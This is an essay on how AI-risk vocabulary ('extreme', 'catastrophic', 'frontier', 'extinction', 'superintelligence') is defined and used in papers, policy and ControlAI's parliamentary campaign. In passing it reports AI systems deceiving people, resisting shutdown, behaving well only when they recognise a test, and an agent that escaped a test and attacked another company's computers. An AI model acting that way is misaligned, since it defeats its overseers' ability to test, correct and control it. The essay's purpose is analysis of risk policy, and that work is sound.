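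These figures are much lower than those in earlier writing on global catastrophes. The earthquake and tsunami that struck Japan in 2011 killed about 18,000 people and did more than $200 billion of damage, so an AI disaster of roughly that size would count as extreme. In the Cambridge researchers' evidence to the House of Lords in 2021, the lowest threshold for an "extreme" risk was 10 million deaths. Two years later, the same phrase covered disasters less than a hundredth of that size. Shahar Avin contributed to both documents.

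The main text of the 2023 paper never mentions extinction or existential risk. One of its authors, Bengio, signed the statement on extinction in the same month, so the omission isn't evidence that they thought extinction impossible. The paper cites a survey to show that researchers take extreme risks seriously, but the survey asked about something far bigger than the paper's threshold. In 2022, 36 per cent of the AI researchers who responded thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". That result gives little indication of how likely they think a disaster that kills 30,000 people would be.

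Shevlane and colleagues worked out what to test for by starting from an extreme harm and asking what a model would need to be able to do to cause it. Their list of nine dangerous capabilities includes exploiting flaws in software, deceiving people, helping to build weapons, and spreading to other computers while earning money to pay for them. They say developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that a criminal used it or that it had bad aims of its own. A second set of tests checks for such aims, for instance by seeing whether the model resists being shut down. Before the wider release of GPT-4 and Claude, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had already tested whether they could spread by themselves. Google DeepMind was building a game in which a model has to steer an unsuspecting person into using a particular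 word.

The authors left out "structural risks", which depend especially heavily on how AI interacts with wider social, political and economic forces. For example, every bank might start using AI traders because its rivals do, and the traders' combined behaviour might cause a crash. Each model might have passed every test, because the cause lies mostly outside any single model. The authors considered such risks important, but model testing reveals less about them. They also left out accidents caused by incompetent models, for which ordinary accuracy tests were more useful.

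A tester who followed the Shevlane method could easily miss one route to harms that the Shevlane definition includes. The decline of public debate and the disempowerment of governments are both on the list of extreme harms, yet both could easily come about structurally, with no single model to blame. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) says that AI systems would not need to scheme for power if people simply gave it to them. In its account, companies, governments and armies that pay people to check an AI's decisions could lose out to competitors that don't, until AI systems hold important roles throughout society.

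### How a consensus paper became a paper about "extreme" risks

Bengio and colleagues changed their paper's title between versions. The October 2023 title refers only to "AI risks". The section on dangers is headed "Societal-scale risks", a phrase from the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, and the word "extreme" doesn't appear anywhere in the argument. The May 2024 version is titled "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", and its abstract also mentions "extreme risks", citing the same statement on extinction as its source.

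The new word made the title stronger by narrowing the subject from AI risks in general to the gravest ones. But in the abstract it replaced a more exact word, so a reader who didn't follow the reference would not learn that the earlier warning was about everyone dying.

Both versions mention extinction later in the text. In the first, the authors warned that unchecked progress could end in a large-scale loss of life and of the biosphere, and in "the marginalization or even extinction of humanity". The later version still refers to the "extinction of humanity". Anyone who reads past the first page can see what the authors had in mind, but many people read only titles and abstracts.

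### Catastrophic risks

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) preferred "catastrophic" in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which they wrote for a wide audience, with stories and pictures. All three worked at the Center for AI Safety, and the paper came out the month after the center's statement on extinction. A catastrophe in their sense has "devastating consequences for vast numbers of people", but they gave no number of deaths. Catastrophic risks include existential ones, from which humanity could never recover, such as extinction and a permanent dystopia.

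Hendrycks and colleagues grouped the risks by cause: people who use AI to do harm, competition that pushes companies and armies to take dangerous shortcuts, accidents inside organisations, and AI systems that escape control. Shevlane and colleagues had left out structural causes such as competition, but Hendrycks and colleagues could include it because they weren't designing tests for individual models. Their proposals for dealing with competition include safety regulation, agreements between countries and public control of general-purpose AI.

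They used the broad word because smaller harms can grow into larger ones. Inequality, disinformation, cyberattacks and automation already hurt people, and AI could make each of them bad enough to cause an irreversible disaster. Mass surveillance, for example, might eventually support a totalitarian government that nobody could remove. The authors warned that ignoring the lesser harms would make them seem normal and could lead society to "drift into danger". They also noted that society was increasingly willing to deal with various AI risks, and concluded that people shouldn't focus solely on the existential ones.

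But they went back to the older vocabulary when they discussed how much caution is enough. In an appendix of common questions, they asked whether the benefits of AI might justify the risks, and answered that "extinction is forever". They wanted developers to go slowly enough to reduce existential risk to a negligible level, such as less than 0.001 per cent per century. This argument depends on the word "extinction", because a society can recover from a catastrophe and might reasonably accept a small chance of one in return for cures and wealth.

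*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) complains that writers use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" without making clear whether they mean different things, and cites Hendrycks and colleagues as an example. The example is a little unfair, since they explain the difference in their introduction, but the complaint is correct about the field. Even writers who define "catastrophic" carefully disagree about how large a catastrophe must be and whether extinction counts as one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as an example and treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), from the same month, requires harm to about a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people, and reserves "catastrophic" for disasters that humanity can recover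 from.

| Source | Term | Size of the harm | Whether the term includes existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues | extreme | tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars, or grave political disruption | not stated, but permanent human disempowerment would qualify |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | catastrophic | devastating for vast numbers of people, with no figure | yes |
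| *Dimensional Characterization* | catastrophic | for example several million deaths, or severe disruption to the global order | yes |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | catastrophic | about 10 per cent of the world's population affected | no |

Under the definition in the last row, people need only be "affected", so mass unemployment could qualify. Because the definitions vary this much, these words work as policy terms only if each document defines them.

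### How "frontier AI" acquired its danger

"Frontier" had a longer and more positive history. The linguist Brigitte Nerlich, who traced the phrase "frontier AI" for Making Science Public, started with the Oxford English Dictionary. In October 2023 it had no entry for the phrase, but it defined the adjective "frontier" as being at the cutting edge of research or technology. Its examples include one from 1955 about guided missiles and one from 2018 that lists AI, blockchain and biometrics among technologies that could help with health and development.

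In two news stories from 2018, "frontier" was still a neutral word meaning new or advanced. In March, China's science minister, Wan Gang, promised to train experts for "frontier AI-related science issues". He did mention privacy, jobs and national security, but as challenges that AI in general might bring. In April, *CIO Magazine* described China as a leader in "frontier AI research such as deep learning".

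The term "frontier" became linked with disaster in 2023. In May, Shevlane and colleagues loosely defined the frontier as models that are close to or above the average ability of the most capable existing models, and that also differ from other models in their scale, design or mix of abilities. Danger wasn't part of the definition, but they expected extreme risks to be concentrated at the frontier because a more capable model offers more ways to do harm and researchers understand a novel one less well.

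In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues) defined a frontier model as one that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to put the public at grave risk. The British government soon adopted much the same definition. The paper's examples of such capabilities included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, producing personalised disinformation with little instruction, and evading human control by deception.

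Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI, said later that year that OpenAI had coined the term, but Nerlich's searches show that the phrase is older. His claim is more plausible if he meant the new, dangerous sense, since four of the 24 authors gave OpenAI as an affiliation and the company put the paper on its website. But most of the authors worked at universities, think-tanks and other companies.

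The definition covers models that "could" have dangerous capabilities because Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to assess a model before and during its training, when nobody yet knows what it will be able to do. Rules that covered only models with proven dangerous capabilities would apply too late. In 2023 they thought that no model in use had yet shown such capabilities, but they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might.

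Anderljung and colleagues also restricted the definition to foundation models, which leaves out some dangerous software. In 2022 researchers took a system for discovering medicines and adjusted it to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it had produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. This system isn't frontier AI under the definition because it did only one thing, but a foundation model that someone could adapt to the same purpose would be. They thought that narrower laws would deal better with single-purpose systems, since the people who build them intend the danger or can at least foresee it.

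In a footnote they explained that they had avoided the obvious alternative, "general-purpose AI", because the European Union was already using it in its draft AI Act and they feared confusion. They regarded frontier AI as a narrower class of general-purpose systems with relatively advanced and new abilities. The *International AI Safety Report* later used "general-purpose AI" instead.

The authors acknowledged that their definition was "lacking in sufficient precision to be used for regulatory purposes", and that it wasn't clear how dangerous a capability had to be to qualify. Some of them would have preferred to leave danger out and define frontier development as any attempt to create new and broad capabilities. A regulator could then decide which projects the rules covered without first judging how dangerous each one was.

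An appendix considers ways to make the definition exact. A regulator could keep a list of dangerous capabilities, but might keep adding to it until the rules burdened everybody. The simplest option is to cover any foundation model trained with more than a set amount of computing, such as 10<sup>26</sup> basic arithmetic operations, which would have cost roughly $100 million or more in 2023. Developers plan their computing carefully, so they would know before training whether the rules applied. But as methods improve, the same amount of computing produces a more capable model each year, so models below the threshold would gradually become more dangerous. Someone could also take a freely available model from just below the threshold and train it further. The appendix suggests lowering the threshold over time, and concludes that none of the options is fully satisfying. *Frontier AI Auditing*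 (2026) gives the computing used in a model's initial training as an example of a proxy that went wrong.

Two cases show how far this definition is from the ordinary sense of "frontier", the most advanced models of the day. GPT-2 was among the most advanced language models of 2019, but Bengio and colleagues recall that it could not reliably count to ten, and it is hard to see how it could have posed a severe risk to public safety. Now suppose that a future model can guide a beginner through making a deadly virus. Three years later there are fifty better models, but the old one is as dangerous as ever and anyone can now download it. Under the definition of Anderljung and colleagues, it is still frontier AI unless defences against such viruses have improved.

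Many later definitions of "frontier" would exclude the virus adviser. *Frontier AI Auditing* covers general-purpose systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded, uses a similar twelve-month rule. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that a system with poor general scores may still be dangerous in one area.

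Other writers have mixed the two meanings or drawn the boundaries differently. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) defines frontier models as cutting-edge or highly capable ones that "also may possess" hazardous capabilities, which leaves it unclear whether a harmless one counts. Qiao and colleagues define frontier AI by capability and set no computing threshold. They include models that lead in a specialised field, so the toxic-molecule system might qualify under their definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (November 2026) still found no single agreed definition.

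### Harms that people can measure

Despite these problems, the newer words have the advantage that people can connect them to something they can check. Officials can count deaths and dollars, and testers can learn a lot about what a model can do, but nobody can test for the permanent loss of humanity's potential. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sensibly recommends that a risk threshold be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict on a model. A threshold based on "existential" in the broad sense cannot meet that standard, because people disagree about which futures are good.

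Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) illustrates what such testing might involve with the example of a model that could talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. In the ideal experiment, researchers would give determined beginners basic equipment and the model, then compare their success with that of a group without the model. Nobody can run this experiment, because it would involve producing and releasing weapons.

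Karnofsky therefore described some substitutes. Volunteers could attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless microbe. A human expert could play a future AI, answering beginners' questions in a chat window, so that researchers learn which steps are hardest. The cheapest substitute, and the most common in 2024, was to quiz the model on chemistry and biology. Answering quiz questions is easier than advising a real weapon-maker, so a model that does badly probably isn't dangerous in that way, though one that does well might be.

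These tests measure ability, but the harm that follows also depends on who uses the model, how good the defences are and luck. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* acknowledges that a complete model of the risks is extremely difficult to build, and that companies commonly use capability as a stand-in. Anderljung and colleagues considered having regulators estimate the scale and probability of harm directly, but warned that this would be "exceedingly difficult and contentious". When a definition mentions tens of thousands of deaths, the figure mainly helps people decide which abilities to worry about, and is not a death toll calculated for a particular model.

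Testers can miss abilities too. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that it gave much better answers when prompted to reason step by step. Shevlane and colleagues also warn that a model might recognise a test and deliberately behave well, and that people might trust the test results too much.

A further objection is that death counts miss some of the worst outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that deaths alone cannot measure the severity of an existential catastrophe, because biological survival, a civilisation's capacities and people's control over their own lives are separate. Shevlane and colleagues added political disruption to their definition to allow for this, but nobody has a unit for the quality of public debate. The argument from measurement therefore works well for weapons and cyberattacks,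 less well for loss of control, and hardly at all for slow political harms.

### Cooperation without agreement about extinction

Another advantage of the newer terms is that people can use them together without agreeing on whether AI might kill everyone. Karnofsky's "if-then commitments" rely on this. A company promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if the protections aren't ready. People who expect the ability to arrive soon can support this because it should bring protections soon, and people who think it will never arrive can support it because the company would then have to do little more than run tests.

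Karnofsky had helped develop the idea in 2023, and Bengio and colleagues called for such commitments that October. In their 2024 version, they made a similar point about "safety cases", the arguments a developer must produce to show that a system is safe. They thought governments could require these even while people disagreed about how advanced AI would become, because the developer of a weak system would have little trouble making the case.

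Critch had also wanted agreement, but he recommended "extinction" because people could agree on what the word means. Karnofsky wanted people who disagree about what is likely to agree on what to do. "Extinction" has the clearer meaning, but "catastrophic" lets more people agree on what to do before they have made up their minds about the future.

The disagreement returns, however, when precautions have serious drawbacks, even between people who use the same word and assign the same probability. Suppose two officials both accept that a model carries a 1 per cent chance of an "extreme" disaster. One is thinking of 50,000 deaths, which makes the expected loss 500 lives. The other is thinking of the death of everyone on Earth, which makes it about 80 million, before counting future generations. The first might reasonably refuse to delay a useful medical system by six months, while the second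 would think the delay worthwhile.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the compromise for a different reason. It describes conditions that someone might have written in 2020 and argues that AI models have since met or nearly met all of them. It says companies should therefore act as though they had promised to follow those conditions, and pause until safety researchers agree on the necessary protections and the companies have put them in place. The post concedes that people could dispute whether AI has met the conditions. A bigger weakness is that no company made these promises, so none has broken them. Still, the post identifies a real danger for anyone who accepted the compromise because they expected trouble soon. The protections will never be put in place if people keep revising the conditions as models approach them.

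### No single point of danger

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI and one of Shevlane's co-authors, prefers some of the newer terms for a different reason. He is wary of language, such as "AGI", that suggests the risks from AI become catastrophic at one identifiable point. He would rather talk about risks from "increasingly advanced AI systems", a phrase that doesn't imply everything is fine until AGI arrives.

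The same worry applies to "superintelligence". An official who hears that the danger comes from superintelligence may decide there is nothing to do until somebody builds one. But an AI could be very dangerous without being better than people at everything. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system able to hack computers or create biological weapons would be a serious threat even if it couldn't iron a shirt.

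Anderljung and colleagues illustrated the gradual view with four imaginary systems. The first is a chatbot that can answer simple school questions about biology and poses no severe risk. The second reads scientific papers as well as a person but has no new ideas. Testers have found no severe risk in it, but they are far from certain. The third can help to design vaccines, but without strong safeguards it could also predict which pathogens would escape vaccines. The fourth, and most dangerous, can design a new pathogen and order its manufacture without help, and could cause a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19. They wanted the restrictions on a model to depend on where it falls in this range, which is more useful than asking whether it is superintelligent.

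"Frontier" suits this approach because the frontier moves. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds practical reasons for watching it. New capabilities are most likely to appear there first, which gives governments a preview of what many other people, including criminals, will soon have. Only a few companies work there, so a government can monitor them without a huge new staff. The second advantage depends on the best models remaining expensive to build. Anderljung and colleagues were uncertain whether they would, and thought that if millions of people could build such models, regulators might have to concentrate on how people use them.

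However, rules need thresholds, and the newer terms soon came with many. "Sufficiently dangerous" is one, 10<sup>26</sup> operations is another, and Karnofsky calls the capability that triggers a commitment a "tripwire". Separate thresholds for each danger are probably better than one for all of them. But these thresholds mean that Garfinkel's argument supports "increasingly advanced AI" better than it supports "frontier AI" as Anderljung and colleagues defined it. Garfinkel uses "frontier" only for the most advanced systems of the time. To group systems by how dangerous they are, he sometimes uses "high-risk systems", and he accepts that the two groups won't match exactly.

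There may also be a real threshold. Anderljung and colleagues thought that dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly as models grow, and that nobody could reliably predict when. If AI systems become able to escape human control permanently, the difference between the last model before that point and the first one after it would matter more than any other, and describing AI as steadily advancing would obscure that difference. Garfinkel could reply that nobody knows how to identify such a point in advance, which is a good reason not to name a date or a model but doesn't show that no such point exists.

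## The case for saying "extinction" and "superintelligence"

Some researchers and campaigners want people who fear extinction to say "extinction", and people who want nobody to build superintelligence to say "superintelligence". They complain that milder words mislead listeners about what the speaker fears and therefore about what it would take to prevent it. If AI could permanently escape human control, an official who has heard only about "severe risks" from "frontier models" may have missed the main danger.

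### Soares and the charge of evasion

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that has worked on the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he urged people, even those who work in policy, to say what they actually believe about those dangers "loudly and often".

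Soares recalls a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest comment any of them made was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that their own worries were much bigger. They feared that superintelligence might end up "wiping us completely off the map", and thought this could begin within three years.

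Soares thinks that talking about smaller harms draws attention away from the real problem and makes the speaker sound evasive. Someone who believed that everyone was going to die would be unlikely to ask for annual paperwork, so a listener who hears both the fear and the request may suspect a hidden motive. Soares also thinks that people are more likely to treat a belief as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it. He is asking speakers to be plain about what they believe, not harsh in tone, and he accepts that arrogance can cause a backlash.

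The dinner is weak evidence because it involved one unnamed official, who may have been unusual. Soares admits that he can't share details of such conversations and that some people think the officials are only saying what their supporters want to hear.

### The dispute over SB 1047

Soares also discusses SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. He says it more or less required companies to file annual safety reports. That description leaves out an important requirement that developers of the largest models keep the ability to shut them down. Some of Soares's friends helped draft the bill, and he had advised making it much more explicit about the threat of extinction and including rules strong enough to avert it.

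One of those friends took the veto as proof that the advice was wrong. The friend thought the bill was slightly too controversial and might have survived if the drafters had weakened it a little more. Soares thought it was too mild for anyone to understand. He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put America behind China, and to J.D. Vance, who said it would entrench existing technology companies. Soares took their comments as signs that politicians saw such rules as ordinary regulation of a young industry and hadn't grasped that the purpose was to keep everyone alive.

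He concedes that he and his friend each fitted the outcome to what they already believed, so it "didn't actually discriminate between our views". He is right, because nobody knows what would have happened to a blunter bill or a weaker one. The remarks from Cruz and Vance don't help much either. Both were politicians from other states with no vote on SB 1047, and a politician can understand a warning about extinction, disbelieve it, and keep talking about China. Newsom's explanation fits neither theory well. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security, and it isn't clear that a louder warning or a weaker bill would have satisfied him.

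When readers challenged him, Soares explained that he had wanted a different bill, designed openly around the threat of extinction, rather than the same bill with more frightening language. He recalled expecting such a bill to be less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he allowed that this might be hindsight. The two friends were therefore partly judging different things. The drafter wanted a law, and on that measure Soares has no good answer to a reader who asked which opponents would have supported a stronger bill. The companies and investors who lobbied against the mild version surely would not have.

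### Praise for a blunt book

Soares had newer evidence in the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. This evidence is selective because publishers don't print refusals, but Soares anticipated that objection and gave a partial account of how people had responded. He recalled approaching seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. Most of the people he reached through loose personal connections, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, also endorsed the book. But few of the famous people who received unsolicited emails replied, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment.

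Five out of seven is a good result, though the sample is tiny and the authors chose whom to ask. The dispute is over how members of Congress would react, and those who praised the book in private would not yet do so in public. The praise also doesn't show that a softer book would have done worse. Still, the friend who had helped to draft SB 1047 said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their picture of what Washington would accept, but added that success in 2025 doesn't show that the same bluntness would have worked in 2023.

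### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

The campaign group ControlAI has carried out a larger test by asking British politicians to sign a statement containing the word "extinction". Gabriel Alfour, who devised the group's lobbying plan, explained the reasoning behind it in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026). He divides the work into getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them to care and helping them to act. He says most policy organisations behave as though persuasion were the hard part, and so worry about looking respectable and about the "Overton window", the range of ideas politicians can discuss without seeming extreme.

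Alfour thinks persuasion is the easiest step, because people already care about staying alive. In his experience, most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction, so nobody can know yet whether they would reject the idea. He also thinks that people at policy organisations who believe in the risk and don't make that clear are being dishonest, whether or not their caution works.

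ControlAI began briefing British parliamentarians in late 2024. In *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, García Martínez (2026) recalls that when she and her colleagues first showed the statement to several MPs and staffers, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything with "extinction" in it, and that she sometimes believed them. By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. These signatures are better evidence than the book's endorsements because people who knew Parliament had predicted that nobody would sign.

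*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), by lgonza and a co-author, gives the most detailed figures. Both belong to a group that works with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they declare. By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three full-time advisers, who started with no contacts in Parliament, had held more than 160 meetings. By comparison, Zero Hour, a climate campaign, won the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, on a subject that politicians already knew well. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on European Union membership, signed up 87 MPs in a year with help from Boris Johnson and a sympathetic press.

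About 48.5 per cent of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. That is a high rate for such an unfamiliar cause, but about half heard the plain claim in person and didn't sign. They may not all have been unconvinced, since politicians decline to sign statements for many reasons, but the figure suggests that Alfour was too quick to skip the persuasion step.

The British statement opens by reporting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called for action on the risk of extinction. A politician can agree that those people said so without believing them. The statement itself claims that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and it asks for binding rules that the government had already promised. The signatories therefore endorsed a text containing the word "extinction", but they committed themselves mainly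 to its claims about security and regulation.

One reader who commented on Alfour's essay was unimpressed that the 112 signatories at that time included only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons, and noted that 33 had recently signed a motion about the dangers of chatbots. He looked up five of the MPs at random and found only one, Ben Lake, speaking about superintelligence. Another reader argued that signing a vague statement is easy, but politicians will pass a law that stops companies from making a lot of money only if they accept the beliefs behind it. Alfour replied that he wanted a series of public actions, each more difficult and important than the last.

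Some of those actions followed. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with help from ControlAI, drafted an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres in an emergency. lgonza and a co-author report that 11 MPs co-sponsored it. In September Sobel introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, and more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government replied that the bill was not the right approach. On 26 October, Mansfield (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* that Lake would use a debate that evening to ask for limits on superintelligence and an international agreement.

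The signatures led to more than the sceptical reader expected, although the request for a ban attracted fewer names than the milder statement and did not persuade the government. The March amendment's definition of an emergency also avoids the campaign's main word and refers to "severe large-scale harm to human life". The amendment names superintelligence as a possible cause that ministers would have to report on. Even politicians who had signed a statement about extinction used something close to the official vocabulary when they wrote a legal trigger.

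The campaign's wording can't explain all of its progress, because the news was changing too. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped a test and attacked another company's computers (Ahmed, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026). In September two researchers at Anthropic warned that AI could lead to human extinction, and a growing number of American lawmakers then called for regulation (Reuters, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules*, 2026). This fits Alfour's view that the plain claim can move politicians, but the warning came from employees of a leading company and followed a real incident, so its wording may have mattered less than who gave it and when.

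ControlAI's history gives some support to Soares's warning about evasiveness. The group had earlier campaigned against deepfakes, which are faked images, video or audio of real people. Another reader of Alfour's essay called that campaign misleading and guessed that its real purpose had been to slow AI down. Alfour rejected the charge and defended the campaign's arguments, but even if he was right, campaigning about a lesser harm had made at least one reader suspect a hidden motive.

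### Stronger words and stronger demands

Writers who put "extinction" in a title tend to want much more than tests and reports. *Taking Control: Policies to Address Extinction Risks from Advanced AI* (2023), by ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, argues that voluntary promises from companies would not be enough. It proposes a worldwide limit on the computing power used to train any AI system, and an international consortium that would oversee the most advanced work and could halt development in an emergency. It also calls for developers to provide evidence, before dangerous experiments, that the risk of extinction would stay below an acceptable level.

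*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI, compared four paths: light regulation much like today's, an American national project to build advanced AI first, a standoff in which countries sabotage each other's projects, and an international "off switch" leading to a coordinated halt. They judged the risk of catastrophe unacceptable on every path except the last. Their title mentions only extinction, but they also worried about war between great powers, misuse by criminals and permanent authoritarian rule.

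These demands go well beyond those in the 2023 papers on "extreme risks" and "frontier AI", which mostly concerned how to test and regulate models while development continued. The difference comes partly from the size of the harm. People can write better rules after a disaster that leaves survivors, but precautions against extinction have to work the first time. A halt looks more reasonable if nobody knows how to ensure that they will.

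But the word alone doesn't lead people to demand a halt. People who already want a halt have a good reason to choose a title that justifies one. The 2023 statement on extinction asked for very little, and the leaders' appeal of September 2026 asked for much more in milder words. Some people who think extinction is quite likely still oppose a simple call to stop because they fear a badly designed halt could make things worse. García Martínez quotes a fellow campaigner's warning that a paper with "extinction risk" in its title doesn't reduce the risk just by being published.

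The word "superintelligence", which campaigners used in their 2025 statement, has since appeared in proposed laws. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence in the United States, with prison sentences of up to 20 years, and pausing other advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of AI companies supported the bill but that it was unlikely to pass Congress.

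The bill had to define superintelligence, and its definition made the familiar word less clear. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary by Sanders and Casar, defines it as any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. That is a much lower standard than Bostrom's, and some AI systems of 2026 arguably meet it already. *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI's home page, gives a third definition: AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". A ban using the bill's definition would take effect much earlier than one using ControlAI's, so people who agree to prohibit superintelligence may be agreeing to very different laws.

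### Alarm without a mechanism

Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, complained, with good reason, that the 2023 statement warned of extinction without explaining how AI might cause it. The statement compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but most people know how a virus or a bomb kills. Without a similar explanation for AI, readers can't judge how likely the disaster is or which precautions would prevent it.

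The 22-word statement was too short to include an explanation of how AI might cause extinction, which let people sign who agreed on the danger but not on how it would come about. Milder terms such as "catastrophic risk" don't describe a mechanism either, and campaigners can explain one in conversation. García Martínez found that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when AI systems deceive people or resist being shut down, no engineer has programmed them to. Lake's speech drew on experiments by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for such behaviour. The sceptical reader of Alfour's essay pointed out that Apollo is the kind of testing organisation Alfour had dismissed as a distraction.

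Cristianini's complaint still applies to some of the campaign's public material. ControlAI says on its home page that nobody knows how to control superintelligent AI and that building it could cause human extinction, but its summary leaves out the steps between building it and extinction. A sympathetic reader of Alfour's essay suggested giving politicians a few believable, highly specific scenarios, which would meet the objection while keeping the word "extinction".

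### Who is left out

Talk of extinction may also exclude people who fear job losses, fraud or war and find the end of humanity far-fetched. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticises a technical community focused on existential risk for raising the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anxiety and anger into political action. Using "catastrophic" would include more of these people, as Karnofsky's commitments were meant to do.

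Soares replies that people can state their real fear and still cooperate with those who don't share it. Luciana Berger, for example, a member of the House of Lords who helps lead the British campaign, told Ahmed that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence. But she also wanted serious investment in British AI so that the country would depend less on America and China.

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues that "extinction" can bring governments together. A lesser catastrophe might fall mainly on a rival, and a government might accept some risk of that in exchange for an advantage. Browne (2026) argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that could extinguish humanity, and that all governments should in principle be able to agree to prohibit it.

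This works only if governments believe the danger is real and trust each other to stop. Vance, by then vice-president, had already read a detailed forecast of runaway AI when an interviewer asked him whether America could pause if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. According to Soares, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Soares was encouraged that Vance was discussing the real problem, but some of Soares's friends thought the answer showed that Vance was determined to keep racing.

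## The case that "existential" and "frontier" both serve AI companies

Some critics object both to alarming words such as "existential" and to milder ones such as "frontier". They think both kinds help AI companies by making their products sound immensely powerful. They also think these words draw attention to imagined disasters and away from harms that AI already causes. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics quoted in Making Science Public, gives the example of systems used in policing and job interviews that are inaccurate and prejudiced against women, disabled people and people of colour.

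Some of these critics claim that companies use the words because they profit from them. Others claim that the words help companies and draw attention away from other problems, whatever the speaker intends. Evidence for one claim doesn't necessarily support the other.

### A limited supply of attention

An early version of the argument about effect appeared in the magazine *Noema* in 2023, soon after the statement on extinction. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accepted that most researchers who raised the alarm were probably sincere, but thought they had overlooked the side effects. They argued that governments can pass only so many laws a year and academics have limited time and money, so making extinction a global priority would leave less for other problems, including privacy, cybersecurity, biased software and the effect of AI on workers.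 They compared the risk to that of an asteroid strike. A large asteroid has hit the Earth before, but governments spend relatively little on preventing another strike because other dangers are more pressing.

Richards and colleagues also compared the case for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because damnation would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so on this reasoning even a very unlikely extinction outweighs every ordinary problem. They therefore thought that prioritising existential risk could damage work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true".

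In one of their examples, a government worried about AI escaping human control might restrict the open release of models. That could make AI less transparent and monopolies harder to prevent.

Limited time alone doesn't establish the asymmetry, because an hour spent on biased hiring software is also an hour not spent on loss of control. The comparison with Pascal's wager doesn't establish it either, because many people who fear extinction don't think it is a remote possibility. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at one in ten, which is high enough to justify some effort without appealing to infinite stakes.

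The argument depends on the claim that extinction by AI is extremely unlikely. Richards and colleagues believed this because AI relies on people for electricity, chips and cables, and would need a fully automated economy to do without them. Building one would take a long time, and each major step would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene. But people might not want to intervene, and could pass every checkpoint knowingly. In the account that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues gave the same year, companies and armies hand over control because their competitors are doing it.

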